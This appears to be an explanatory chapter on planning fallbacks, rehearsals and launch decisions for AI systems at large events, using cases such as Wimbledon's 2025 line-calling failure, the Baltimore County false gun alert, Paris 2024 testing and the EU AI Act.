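A measured error rate only describes a system that is switched on and receiving live pictures, so organisers also need a fallback, a prepared way of doing the job when the AI system fails or staff switch it off. The fallback also has to start in time. At the concert in the earlier example, a patch of crowd can go from the alert level of four people per square metre to the limit of six in five minutes, so a fallback that takes ten minutes to start would be too late.

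### Choosing a fallback

When the concert's crowd-monitoring software fails, some of its functions may still work. If none do, a second system or the staff can take over, or the organisers can stop the activity that depended on the software. The table uses invented figures to show how the organisers might set up each option.

| Fallback | Who decides | Trigger | Time to take effect | Staff already in place |
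|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced function: the software analyses only the ten most important cameras | Automatic | The server falls 10 s behind | 5 s | Operators to watch the other 40 pictures |
| Second system: separate sensors count people entering and leaving each area | Control-room supervisor | No results from the main system for 15 s | 20 s | An operator who has used the sensors' display |
| Manual working: operators scan every picture and spotters watch from platforms | Any operator | No automatic count is available | 20 s, plus about a minute to look at every picture | Spotters with radios |
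| Stopping: stewards close the entrances, then the band pauses | Safety officer | Nobody can see a crowded area for two minutes | 1 min for the entrances, several for the show | Gate teams, and somebody beside the stage manager |

Staff shouldn't need permission for a change that takes little effort and is easy to reverse. If an operator switches to manual working by mistake, the result is a few minutes of extra work. One senior person should decide whether to stop the show, because stopping it by mistake could hurt people if 60,000 of them head for the exits together. That person needs the authority to act without first phoning the promoter, who loses money if the show stops.

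Reduced function suits visitor assistants well. If the external language model service goes offline, the assistant can offer a menu of fixed answers, provided somebody has written, translated and checked them beforehand. Reduced function is riskier in crowd monitoring, because a camera without analysis produces no alerts, just like a camera watching a safe area. The display therefore has to show which cameras are not being analysed.

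A fallback system needs its own tests. An assistant that switches to another company's model has to pass the same scenario suite with that model. Spare cameras need the normal set-up, which police in Cardiff skipped when they replaced cameras that had overheated.

Manual fallbacks often fail because there aren't enough staff. If the weapons scanner in the earlier example breaks, its one guard can search only 120 of the 900 visitors who arrive each hour, so the queue grows by 780 an hour. Keeping up would take eight guards. Organisers who can't keep that many in reserve could open the gates earlier or move visitors to other lanes, but they need to know beforehand how many people those lanes can take.

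It is easy to stop an activity that can wait. Police can switch off facial recognition, though they will miss some wanted people, and a tennis umpire can halt a match.

Staff also need a rule for when to switch back to the AI system. A server that has crashed once may crash again, so before relying on it, the concert's operators could run it for ten minutes and compare its counts with what they see.

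### Why an unused fallback decays

Equipment can break in storage without anyone noticing. Suppose a spare server develops a hidden fault once every 1,000 days on average. The chance that it is broken t days after the last check is 1 − e^(−t/1000). That chance is 31% if staff last used the server at the previous year's concert, but 0.7% if they checked it a week ago.

A working spare can still become incompatible with the rest of the system. Passwords expire, riggers move cameras, and engineers update the main software but forget the copy on the spare. These small changes cause no trouble until somebody tries to switch to the spare.

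Trained people also leave. If 40% of stewards quit each year, only 36% of those who took part in a drill remain two years later. The AI system also removes the everyday practice that kept staff skilled in the manual method. An operator who has relied on alerts for three seasons may have lost the habit of scanning the pictures, and nobody will find out until the alerts stop.

Tennis had an experienced manual fallback in its line judges. They had worked at Wimbledon since 1877, according to Fortune (2024), but the tournament removed all of them in 2025. They couldn't be called back in the middle of a match, so the umpire was the only person left on court to call the lines.

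### Three missed calls at Wimbledon

The All England Club, which runs the tournament, announced the change in October 2024. It had tested live electronic line calling during that summer's Championships and considered the technology "sufficiently robust". Players had used the underlying ball-tracking system, Hawk-Eye, to challenge line judges' calls since 2007. In 2025 the system began to announce "out" and "fault" itself. Twelve cameras followed the ball on each court, and 50 operators monitored the footage on 144 screens in a room at the grounds, according to the BBC's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025).

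On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia played Sonay Kartal of Britain on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a backhand well beyond the baseline. The system announced "stop" twice instead of calling the ball out. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play, made a phone call from the chair, and had the players replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova missed a forehand on the replay and lost the game a few points later, according to the match report in the Lethbridge Herald (2025). She still won the match, after accusing the umpire of favouring a local player.

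The club first said the tracking had been off for that one point. After investigating further, it said operators had mistakenly switched off tracking "on part of the server's side of the court for one game", as the BBC's *'Human error'* reported. Three balls landed out in that area without an automated call. Nobody had told the umpire that the tracking was off. He called the first two balls himself and stopped the match on the third, according to the club's statement in Sky Sports (2025).

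In AP's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech*, the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said two other officials should have told the umpire that the system was off. Staff normally switch it off between matches, but someone had done so during this one, and Bolton couldn't say why. She also objected to press reports that called the system AI, since it depends on people to keep it running, but an umpire needs to know that it has stopped whatever it is called.

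Bolton said that the umpire could have ruled on the third ball himself, and that the umpire had followed the protocols and acted "entirely correctly". If both statements are true, the protocol was weak, because it depended on the umpire to fill a gap in the tracking without ensuring that anyone told him about it.

This was a silent failure, at least for the first two balls. The system makes no sound when a ball lands in, so an umpire who hears nothing can't tell whether the shot was good or a camera was disabled. Crowd-monitoring software has the same weakness, because operators expect silence when nothing is wrong.

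Accuracy tests could not have revealed the fault. They compare where the system locates a bounce with where the ball landed, and when tracking is off, the system gives no location, so there is no error to measure. Engineers could have checked 10,000 bounces to the nearest millimetre without learning that an operator could disable part of a court during play. The former player Tim Henman defended the system, telling the BBC, "The technology, when it's activated, works extremely well." He may well be right about its accuracy, but the system also had to stay on throughout the match.

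The 2024 tests were also limited because line judges were still making the calls that year, so a gap in the tracking would not have left an umpire alone with a missed ball. A useful extra test would have needed only a practice court and a stopwatch. An operator would switch off the tracking without warning, the players would hit some balls long, and an observer would time how long the umpire took to discover that the tracking was off.

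The umpire had a sign that the tracking might have failed. The system is supposed to call every ball that lands out, so if an umpire has to call one himself, either he has misjudged the ball or the tracking has failed. If the protocol had required a check with the operators the first time this happened, they could have found the fault two balls before the one that caused the dispute.

### Removing the off switch

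The day after the match, the club removed the operators' ability to deactivate ball tracking manually and said that the error could not happen again. This is a stronger remedy than retraining the operators because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it doesn't alert the umpire when tracking stops for another reason, such as a power cut, a broken camera or a software crash, and the club's statement didn't mention a new warning.

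The remedy could also make it harder to stop a system that is making wrong calls. *The All England Club says video review is coming to six courts* reports that players in a quarter-final later that week had to replay a point because of a system failure. *Fault or future* (2025), by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a "fault" call in the middle of a rally and names Taylor Fritz among the players affected. One wrong call disrupts one point, but if the system had called "fault" in every rally, the match couldn't have continued until somebody silenced it.

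At Wimbledon this risk is probably acceptable, because the umpire can still stop play. The same risk would be much more serious in a system that closes gates or redirects a crowd automatically. France's law on video analysis for Paris 2024 required that users be able to interrupt the software at any time.

Organisers can prevent accidental shutdowns and still keep a quick way to stop the calls. Operators could switch tracking off themselves between matches, but during a match the software would require a second person to confirm and would sound a tone at the umpire's chair. The umpire could have a separate button that silences the calls at once but leaves the tracking running, so engineers can see what is going wrong. Operators and umpires would need to practise using these controls before the tournament.

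For 2026, the club added video review on six courts, with unlimited requests, and scoreboards that show "out" and "fault" calls, according to AP's *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026). Players can challenge the umpire's judgement calls, such as whether a ball bounced twice or touched a player's racket, but not electronic line calls, as Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) explains. It is therefore unclear whether Pavlyuchenkova could have had Kartal's backhand reviewed under the new rules. The scoreboards help people who can't hear the calls, but if the tracking failed they would stay blank, just as they do when a ball lands in.

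### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

At Wimbledon, officials didn't pass on word that a system was off. Armed police came to a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though staff had sent out word that an alert was false.

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. Trained staff in the district's safety office either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Other staff get the alert and any cancellation only "for awareness", according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). On 20 October 2025, the software flagged a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. The district published most of the times below, but the dispatch time comes from a later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026).

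| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison officer review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local police station |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

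The safety office cancelled the false alert after two minutes, but the police response still began 11 minutes later. Officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched four students and found no gun.

Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, and the students also say in their complaint that a notice went out to the original recipients. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation text, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a report by the state's Inspector General for Education. The principal tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

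A cancellation is therefore complete only when every recipient has read it. The alert went to 15 people, five from the school district and ten from the police. If each had a 95% chance of noticing the cancellation, the chance that at least one missed it was 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). With five recipients, it would have been 23%. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so cancellation is the usual outcome and a weak cancellation process has many chances to fail.

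Copies of an alert are even harder to cancel. According to the complaint, the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to colleagues. A screenshot can't show that somebody has since cancelled the alert. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Requiring dispatchers to check an alert's current status before sending armed officers would have given the police one more chance to stop.

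The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school leaders and police twice a year. The first two recommendations address what went wrong on the principal's phone. The inspector general couldn't confirm that the original training sessions took place as described, because the district had no attendance records. The district accepted the recommendations and said it retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. The recommendations, as The Baltimore Banner lists them, don't include requiring recipients to confirm that they have read a cancellation, a step that would have exposed the problem within minutes.

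The four students sued the company, the county and the school authorities in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their claims. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, their lawyers say that the officers had a picture of the student with the crisps but didn't review it before drawing their guns. Omnilert replied that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It had said earlier, in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, that its involvement ended once its system marked the event as resolved. Marking the event as resolved closed the record, but the principal's phone still had a picture of an apparent gunman, and no one was responsible for checking that the principal knew the alert had been canceled.

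The concert could have a similar problem. Suppose an operator reports crowding near the stage, stewards close a gate, and the operator then sees that the alert was false. If the correction appears only on the operator's screen, the gate stays shut and a real crowd builds up outside it. The operator should cancel the alert over the same radio channel that carried it and have each team repeat the message back. Anyone who passed on the alert must also pass on the cancellation. A simple drill is to send a practice alert, cancel it after a minute, and ask every recipient five minutes later whether the danger is real.

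### The order of rehearsal

Rehearsals should start with the equipment and bring in the event staff last. If the server still crashes under normal load, an exercise with hundreds of people mostly wastes their time.

Load tests come first and should exceed the expected peak. Suppose 5% of the concert's audience asks the visitor assistant how to get home in the ten minutes after the last song. That makes 3,000 questions, or five a second on average and perhaps 15 a second in the busiest minute. If the assistant can answer only 12 a second, 180 people are waiting by the end of that minute, and the last of them waits another 15 seconds. Some will lose patience and ask again, which makes the queue longer. Testing at 30 questions a second would cover a peak twice as high as forecast. Engineers should then keep raising the load until the assistant fails, to see whether it slows down, rejects new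 questions or loses old ones.

Crowd-monitoring software needs a different load test, because a picture of 500 people can take more computing than a picture of an empty space. Engineers can feed footage of packed crowds into all 50 camera channels at once. They can run the test for longer than the six hours of the concert, since some faults appear only after hours of use.

The engineers then break one part at a time and check what the staff see.

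| Failure | How testers cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Unplug it | The map marks the area as unwatched, and an operator takes it over |
| Server | Shut it down under full load | The spare takes over, or an alarm sounds |
| Network | Disconnect the main link | Pictures return over the second link within the permitted time |
| Outside model provider | Block the assistant's connection | Visitors get the fixed menu and a way to reach staff |
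| Delayed pictures | Hold the video back by 40 seconds | The screen warns that the picture is old |
| Frozen picture | Repeat the last frame | The screen warns of a fault, although the picture looks normal |

Once staff can handle single failures, testers should combine those that share a cause. Cutting the power to both network links at once shows whether the second link is a real backup.

Partial failures are harder to handle than complete ones. If the model provider goes offline, the assistant gets an error and can switch to its menu. If the provider takes 40 seconds to answer, there may be no error, so the assistant needs a time limit after which it shows the menu. Frozen pictures may not produce an error either, so the software should compare the time stamp on each picture with the control room's clock.

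Rehearsals should also cover deliberate interference. Somebody might cover a camera, flood the network with traffic, steal a password, or phone the control room pretending to be the supplier. Security specialists should test such cases with permission and, where possible, on a separate copy of the system. Staff should recognise that the fault may be an attack, tell the right person and switch to a fallback that the attacker can't disable in the same way. If the backup server uses the same passwords as the main one, a single stolen password may be enough to stop both.

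The last step is a full exercise with the people who will work at the event, at their own desks and with their own radios. Observers introduce problems without warning and record the times. The exercise can reveal practical gaps, such as a night supervisor who doesn't have the key to the equipment room.

### Olympic technology rehearsals

The best published example of such a programme is Paris 2024. Atos, the French company that coordinated the Games' technology, began testing more than 150 applications in April 2023, according to Atos (2023). About 60 specialists did the work at a laboratory in Madrid. The IOC's *Atos supporting athletes and technological innovation on road to Paris 2024* explains that they used real data from earlier Olympics and from Paris test events to check whether the systems could handle peak periods. Atos planned 250,000 hours of testing before the opening ceremony.

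Testing for the Paris 2024 Games progressed from single connections to the whole event. TBR's *Atos Powers 2024 Paris Olympics and Paralympics* lists integration, acceptance, system, event and multisport tests, followed in early 2024 by installation at the venues, disaster recovery and rehearsals. Sports test events at the venues also gave the organisers practice, but only for parts of the operation. Paris 2024's *The Test Events Programme* says that systems outside a particular test could be very basic. A smooth test event therefore couldn't show that everything would work together.

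Atos led two technology rehearsals. The final one ran from 13 to 17 May 2024, ten weeks before the opening ceremony, which left time to fix the problems it revealed. According to Atos (2024), 83 officers put more than 1,000 participants through 1,400 scenarios across 39 venues. The scenarios included staff illness, a server disconnection and a competition delayed by weather, so the rehearsal tested how teams would handle the absence of a key person as well as technical failures.

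Each officer ran about 17 scenarios in five days, and each venue had about 36, or seven a day. There was one officer for every 12 participants, and at that ratio an exercise with 60 concert staff would need five people to run it.

Atos called the rehearsal successful because it found no significant policy issues and improved some processes. This is weak evidence because Atos did not say how many problems the teams solved in time or how long they took to notice them. Even 1,400 problems would teach a team little if they were easy. The systems Atos describes also handle results, accreditation, staffing and similar jobs, and its account mentions no scenario in which AI video analysis failed. The design of the rehearsal is therefore more useful to the concert's organisers than its outcome.

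The staffing plan is worth copying. More than 60 people from the test laboratory were due to move to the Paris venues as results managers (Atos, 2024). People who have spent a year breaking a system are likely to recognise its faults quickly. A centre in Barcelona, with over 80 staff at its busiest, gave remote support (Atos, 2024). Its staff also joined the final rehearsal, so they practised with the teams at the venues.

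Less is public about the 2026 Winter Games in Milan and Cortina, the first for which the consultancy Deloitte coordinated the technology. Deloitte's *Milano Cortina 2026* mentions testing and rehearsals, and a magazine article from the business association AmCham Slovakia (2026) says that Olympic rehearsals simulate peak loads and failures, but neither gives figures. According to teiss' *Inside Italy's cyber command as it braces for AI-driven threats*, the technology operations centre was to have nearly 100 Deloitte specialists and about 300 organising-committee staff. Ten senior experts from Italy's cybersecurity agency were to join them from 4 February, two days before the opening ceremony. That left the ten almost no time to learn how the centre worked, unless they had practised with it earlier.

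### A failover drill for the concert

A failover is the switch from a failed system to its fallback. The concert's organisers can practise one the day before the event, with the operators at their desks and stewards at the gates but no audience. In this example they have no second counting system, so their fallback is to work manually.

During the exercise, an engineer stops the analysis software without warning. The camera pictures keep moving, but the density map stays on its last values, which all look safe. At the same moment, the exercise leader notes on paper that one area of the imaginary crowd has reached four people per square metre and is rising by 0.4 a minute. If the software were running, it would raise an alert within 30 seconds. Observers time every step until the crowd's density begins to fall.

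| Step | First drill | After changes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the map has stopped | 70 s | 15 s |
| Deciding to switch to manual working | 90 s | 15 s |
| Opening the pictures and dividing them up | 40 s | 20 s |
| Looking at every picture once | 65 s | 65 s |
| Steward hears the call and closes the way in | 60 s | 60 s |
| Crowd begins to loosen | 120 s | 120 s |
| Total | 445 s | 295 s |
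| Density reached | 7.0 per m² | just under 6 per m² |

In the first drill, the staff are nearly two and a half minutes too late, and the crowd reaches the density at which people start to move like a fluid. Most of the delay comes before anyone looks at a picture. An operator eventually sees that the map hasn't changed, asks the supervisor, and waits while the supervisor phones the supplier. The staff then find that a password has expired.

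The fixes are simple. The server sends a short signal every five seconds, and an alarm sounds in the control room when three in a row are missing, so staff learn of a failure in 15 seconds. A written rule lets any operator declare a failure without asking for permission. Staff log in to the manual display before the doors open and keep it running on a spare screen.

Looking at the pictures still takes 65 seconds, because four operators share 50 cameras and each needs about five seconds for each of their 12 or 13 pictures. The total is now only five seconds under the five-minute limit, which is too tight. Adding four trained people would cut the viewing time to about 35 seconds. At no cost, the viewing order could also be fixed so that each operator starts with the two most dangerous places. Operators would then see crowding there within ten seconds of the switch, and the total for those areas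 would fall to 240 seconds, when density would be 5.6 people per square metre.

The team should repeat the drill with a frozen picture, with the supervisor absent and with a different shift. Even ten consecutive successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation used for alerts. But the first drill alone revealed an expired password and an unnecessary phone call to the supplier, which would have caused the same delay during the event.

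## Deciding whether to launch

By the day before the concert, the organisers have tested the crowd-monitoring software, set an alert threshold and timed a failover drill. Someone then has to decide whether staff may act on the software's output the next evening.

Deciding not to launch also carries risks. Suppose there are 20 episodes of dangerous crowding in an evening, and stewards working alone would notice 80% of them and miss four. If the software detects 90% of the episodes and the stewards still notice 80% of the rest, only 0.4 episodes go unnoticed on average.

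But people who rely on alerts may look less. Launching the software reduces the number of unnoticed episodes only if

(1 − d)(1 − s₂) < 1 − s₁

where d is the software's detection rate, s₁ is the share of episodes that stewards notice without it, and s₂ is the share of its misses that they notice while using it. If the stewards stop looking altogether, s₂ is zero and the software has to detect more than 80% of episodes to be better than nothing. If it detects 70% and the stewards notice only a fifth of the rest, 4.8 episodes go unnoticed, which is worse than having no software.

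### The launch file

The decision-maker needs a file short enough to read in one sitting. It should start with the requirements as they stood before testing, so that nobody can quietly relax a limit after seeing the results. The test result should appear beside each requirement, with the software version and the number of trials. The number of trials matters because a detection rate of 95% could mean 19 episodes out of 20 or 190 out of 200. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 78% in the first case and at least 92% in the second.

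The file then lists the faults that engineers haven't fixed, along with what triggers each one, what staff will see and who has accepted the risk. A crash that happened once and that nobody could reproduce belongs on this list, because it may happen again.

The file should list the operating conditions alongside the weather forecast and the final stage plan. It also needs drill times for the fallback, since a written plan doesn't show how long people take to carry it out. Training attendance should be recorded, which Baltimore County's schools had not done, and the record checked against the duty roster.

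The file also needs to name one person who can refuse to approve the launch. That person should not work for the supplier or lose money if the system stays off. France's trial of video analysis around Paris 2024 formally had such a person, because a prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use. In Paris, however, that role falls to the prefect of police, whose force was one of the four users that the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) assessed. A prefect who doubts the software can still refuse it, but someone outside the force would find that easier.

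### Options between yes and no

Organisers can launch part of a system. A visitor assistant could open only in the languages in which fluent speakers have checked its answers. Police can limit where they use cameras. Reuters reported that when the Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at a protest, in May 2026, it put the cameras at the approaches to the march and not on the route. The force did this to limit intrusion, but organisers can also leave out sites where the cameras perform badly.

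Shadow running, in which the system operates at a live event without affecting decisions, suits software that has good laboratory results but no history at the venue. The next step is advisory use, in which staff see the alerts but people still make every decision.

Each partial launch needs someone to decide when its limits apply. If the software isn't reliable in rain, for example, a named person has to decide when the rain is heavy enough to matter and then tell the operators.

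The concert's organisers make the launch decision once two weeks before the event, when they can still hire spotters or move a camera, and again on the day, after the last drill. On the day they may only remove functions, because any function they added would go live untested. This is their table on the day, with invented results.

| Part of the system | Requirement | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
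| Density alerts in dry weather | Detect 90% of episodes | 114 of 120 recorded episodes; true rate at least 90% with 95% confidence | Launch as advice to operators |
| Density alerts in rain | Detect 90% of episodes | 17 of 20; true rate could be as low as 66% | Keep the alerts, but have people scan every picture too |
| False alerts | At most 60 an hour | 132 in three hours of shadow running, or 44 an hour | Accept |
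| Camera 31 | Clear view of its whole area | A new video screen hides a third of the area | Exclude it and post a spotter |
| Manual fallback | Crowd starts to loosen within 300 s | 295 s in the last drill | Launch only with four more trained people on duty |
| Automatic gate closing | No gate shuts by mistake | No test with people present | Refuse |

The rain result shows why the file needs to include uncertainty. The measured rate of 85% is only slightly too low, but the true rate could be well under the 80% that stewards manage alone. The four extra people make it possible to keep the alerts on, because they can look at all 50 pictures about once every 65 seconds while the other operators check alerts. This still fits the five-minute limit, because someone who spots crowding directly doesn't need the separate 60-second check.

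### Trial use before adoption

Organizers should introduce a new system in stages. Engineers first run it on recorded footage, then at a live event without staff acting on its output. Next, staff use its output as advice at a smaller event where a failure would do little harm. Staff should depend on it at the main event only after it has performed well in each of these stages.

In a shadow run, the software writes its alerts to a file that the operators can't see. Observers, who also can't see the file, watch the crowd and note the time and place of every dangerous episode. Engineers then match the two records and count correct alerts, false alerts and misses. To show a detection rate above 90%, the software has to detect 29 episodes without a miss, which takes two concerts at 20 episodes a night.

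The organisers need one exception to the secrecy. If the shadow system reports a density near the limit of six people per square metre, the engineer who sees it must be allowed to warn the control room. The trial loses one clean data point, but the warning may prevent an injury.

Staff don't see alerts during a shadow run, so an advisory stage has to follow to show how they respond to them. Police in Western Australia went straight to acting on alerts in a five-month trial of live facial recognition, with 100 operations at 43 places. Three operations at the Perth Royal Show scanned almost 224,000 faces and produced 15 alerts and three arrests, according to KultureGeek's *Reconnaissance faciale*. Across the trial, nine of 292 alerts were false, and officers approached and questioned all nine people. A shadow stage would have spared some of them. The trial also did not measure misses.

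### The Premier League's late offside system

English football's Premier League chose the slower approach. Until April 2025, the video assistant referee (VAR) judged close offsides by picking the frame in which a player kicked the ball and drawing lines on it by hand. Semi-automated offside technology suggests the frame and draws the lines automatically.

While the Premier League was still comparing products, its chief football officer, Tony Scholes, said in the league's *VAR getting us more right decisions but fan experience can improve* that the main obstacle was "edge cases", in which many bodies crowd into one place. These are rare in open play but common at corners, where a system could fail even if it did well on average.

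The league chose a new system from the data company Genius Sports and aimed to start using it during the international breaks of autumn 2024. It missed those dates and faced criticism because other competitions already had a working system. RTÉ reported that Scholes admitted to "severe doubts" after a difficult first few months. The league kept using the manual lines in the meantime.

The system first ran in Premier League matches without affecting decisions. Its first live use was in seven fifth-round FA Cup ties, all at Premier League grounds, according to The FA's *How will semi-automated offside technology work in football?* (2025). In one of them, Bournemouth against Wolverhampton Wanderers, officials had to go back to drawing lines by hand for the kind of crowded scene Scholes had described. The fallback worked, but the check lasted about eight minutes.

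The Premier League launched the system in its own matches on 12 April 2025, in round 32 of 38, as its *Semi-automated offside technology to be introduced in Matchweek 32* announced. Its *Semi-automated offside technology* explains how the system works. Up to 30 cameras per stadium track the ball and as many as 10,000 points on each player's body. Several of the cameras record 100 frames a second, twice the usual broadcast rate. A player running at eight metres a second moves eight centimetres between those frames, compared with 16 at the broadcast rate, so choosing the wrong frame causes a smaller error. The VAR still confirms the frame, players and body part, and can draw the lines by hand if players block the cameras' view.

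The league said that the new system would save about 30 seconds on an average close offside call. It didn't promise better decisions, and said that its offside calls that season were already 100% correct. That figure depends on who reviewed the calls and how much tolerance the lines allow. The time saving is easy to test. If check times have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, timing about 28 close calls with each method would give an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second saving.

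Such a short trial would provide little evidence about the edge cases. If the system fails on one check in 50, there is a 57% chance that 28 checks include no failures. The league could therefore show the time saving within a few weeks and still not know how often the longest delays would return. A published comparison of check times before and after the launch is hard to find, so the 30-second figure is best treated as a forecast.

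### Player avatars and the 2026 World Cup

FIFA, football's world governing body, could less easily delay its launch. It tried its AI-generated player avatars at the Intercontinental Cup in Qatar in December 2025, six months before the World Cup, according to TechInformed. The avatars are 3D copies of players, built from body measurements, that appear in replays of offside decisions. FIFA's secretary general said the avatars strengthen confidence in key decisions, but the article includes no trial results.

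The trial could show whether staff can scan a squad in time and whether the replay reaches the stadium screens, but a tournament of a few matches has too few close offsides to show whether the measurements are right. The measurements need a separate test, because a lifelike picture can make a wrong measurement look convincing. Engineers could place people of known size at surveyed positions on a training pitch and compare each avatar's furthest point with the person's actual furthest point.

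FIFA then used the players' scans at the World Cup. There seem to be no public figures on how many offside calls the system got wrong there, how often it failed or how long checks took, so its reliability at the tournament is unknown. A conspicuous breakdown would probably have made the news, however.

In *The World Cup's VAR fights are a preview of every company's AI*, Tabesh (2026), who studies decision-making, explains the arguments over VAR by separating measurements, such as a player's position, from judgements, such as whether contact deserves a penalty. Better cameras improve the measurements, and the disputes move to the rules about when the VAR should step in. Tabesh also argues that precise offside lines lead fans to expect the same certainty from every decision, so trust can fall as accuracy rises. The essay includes no survey of World Cup fans to support this, but the possibility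 is a good reason to record complaints about the process separately from errors.

### An immovable date

The Premier League could miss its target because it had a working manual method and another match the following week, whereas an Olympic host has only one opening ceremony. Véronique Riotton, who reported on the security part of France's bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, told a parliamentary committee that lack of time before Paris 2024 had affected the choice and set-up of video-analysis systems. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 21* (2025), officials had reassured her that security work for Paris only gathered pace two years before the Games, and she replied that the same causes would produce the same effects.

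Riotton wanted early tests in the mountains because protecting a biathlon course differs from protecting a swimming pool in Paris. Riotton suggested using the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, but the law extending the trial to events such as political summits came only in August, two months after the summit.

A fixed date also changes how people interpret a failed test. A result that would have led to a software fix six months before the event can start to look like bad luck two days before, when the cameras are installed and the press release is out. Agreeing in advance on the pass marks and the last date for a full launch makes a failure harder to dismiss.

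Sponsors add to the pressure to launch when the event uses their product. Lenovo, FIFA's technology partner, supplied the avatars, and one of its executives told TechInformed that they would reflect each player's exact dimensions. There is no public sign that Lenovo pushed FIFA to use something unready, but a sponsor that has advertised a feature loses publicity if the organiser switches it off. The contract can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing the sponsor's agreed publicity and payment whether or not the system runs, and by describing the feature as a trial until it passes its tests.

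### What French law requires

France has written part of the launch file into law. According to France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2023), Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 let software analyse images from security cameras and drones at sports, recreational and cultural events to detect and report certain predetermined events. Examples are a person entering a forbidden area or an abandoned bag.

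Before anyone uses such software, Article 10 requires:

- relevant, adequate and representative data for training and testing, if the software learns from data
- an automatic log that lets people trace how it operated
- human control and a system for managing risks
- a defined way to interrupt it at any moment
- a test phase in conditions like those of real use, with a validation report to attest it

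The software may not use facial recognition or any other biometric data. Under Article 10, as copied in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, it may only draw attention to an event, and its alert alone can't justify a decision about an individual.

The article sets no minimum detection rate, so a validation report proves that testing took place, but somebody still has to judge whether the results are good enough.

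The prefect's authorisation must name the event and give reasons. An authorisation for an event lasts up to a month and can be renewed, but the prefect must suspend it as soon as the conditions for granting it no longer hold, according to the text printed by the Assemblée nationale (2026).

The trial originally ended on 31 March 2025. The law on the 2030 Winter Games, dated 20 March 2026, restarted it and let it run until the end of 2027. A broader security law known as RIPOST, dated 18 August 2026, then extended it to 31 December 2030, so it now covers the Games in February 2030.

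RIPOST also extended the trial to other kinds of events, and to buildings and public places that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports as possible sites (Başhoruz, *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*, 2026). Parliament's text would have let authorisations at permanently exposed sites last as long as the camera permit. The Conseil constitutionnel limited them to renewable three-month periods (Clubic, *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations*, 2026). In October, lawyers were still waiting for the interior minister's list of sites.

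The government argues in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) that more varied and more frequent use will teach evaluators more. That is reasonable, since a few weeks of concerts and matches gave them little to measure. In *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net objects that repeated extensions have made the "experiment" permanent in practice, and asks whether the evaluation committee, which had criticised the technology's usefulness, will continue. More sites will produce better evidence only if someone independent collects it, and a trial also needs a result that would end it. Riotton had proposed such a test, under which France would give up the technology if its usefulness remained unproven in 2028.

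Outside this framework, a system can be unlawful even if it works. The city of Nice used software to analyse its camera images without a specific law authorising it. According to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the data-protection authority (CNIL) inspected the city in April 2023 and formally ordered it in November 2024 to hand over an impact assessment. Clubic reports that the court sided with the CNIL on 30 January 2026, finding that no law allows systematic analysis of this kind. An organiser should therefore settle the legal basis before paying for tests.

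### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and since February 2025 it has banned police from identifying faces in real time in public places, with three exceptions set out in Clubic's *Valérie Pécresse veut tester la reconnaissance faciale dans les transports à Paris*. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and kidnap victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate someone suspected or convicted of a listed offence that carries at least four years in prison. A country also has to pass its own law to use the exceptions, and a judge or independent authority has to approve each search. French police could not simply copy London's use of face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, where the watchlist covers a much wider range of people.

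Where a country permits it, remote facial recognition is "high-risk" under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses. Crowd-density software that identifies nobody isn't on that list. The entry on critical infrastructure covers road traffic and supplies such as water and electricity, but not stadiums. The strictest duties may therefore not apply to crowd-density software, even though it is the system with the most lives at stake. A lawyer should still check each product, because an added function such as profiling visitors could change its status. Offside technology isn't on the list either. A visitor assistant mainly has to make clear that it is an AI system.

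For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires tests against measures and probability thresholds the supplier set beforehand. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the supplier must state the accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it. For remote facial recognition, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law exempts police work from this requirement as disproportionate.

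The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor it in use, keep the logs for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend it and inform the supplier if it presents a serious risk. The supplier has to collect performance data for as long as the system is in use.

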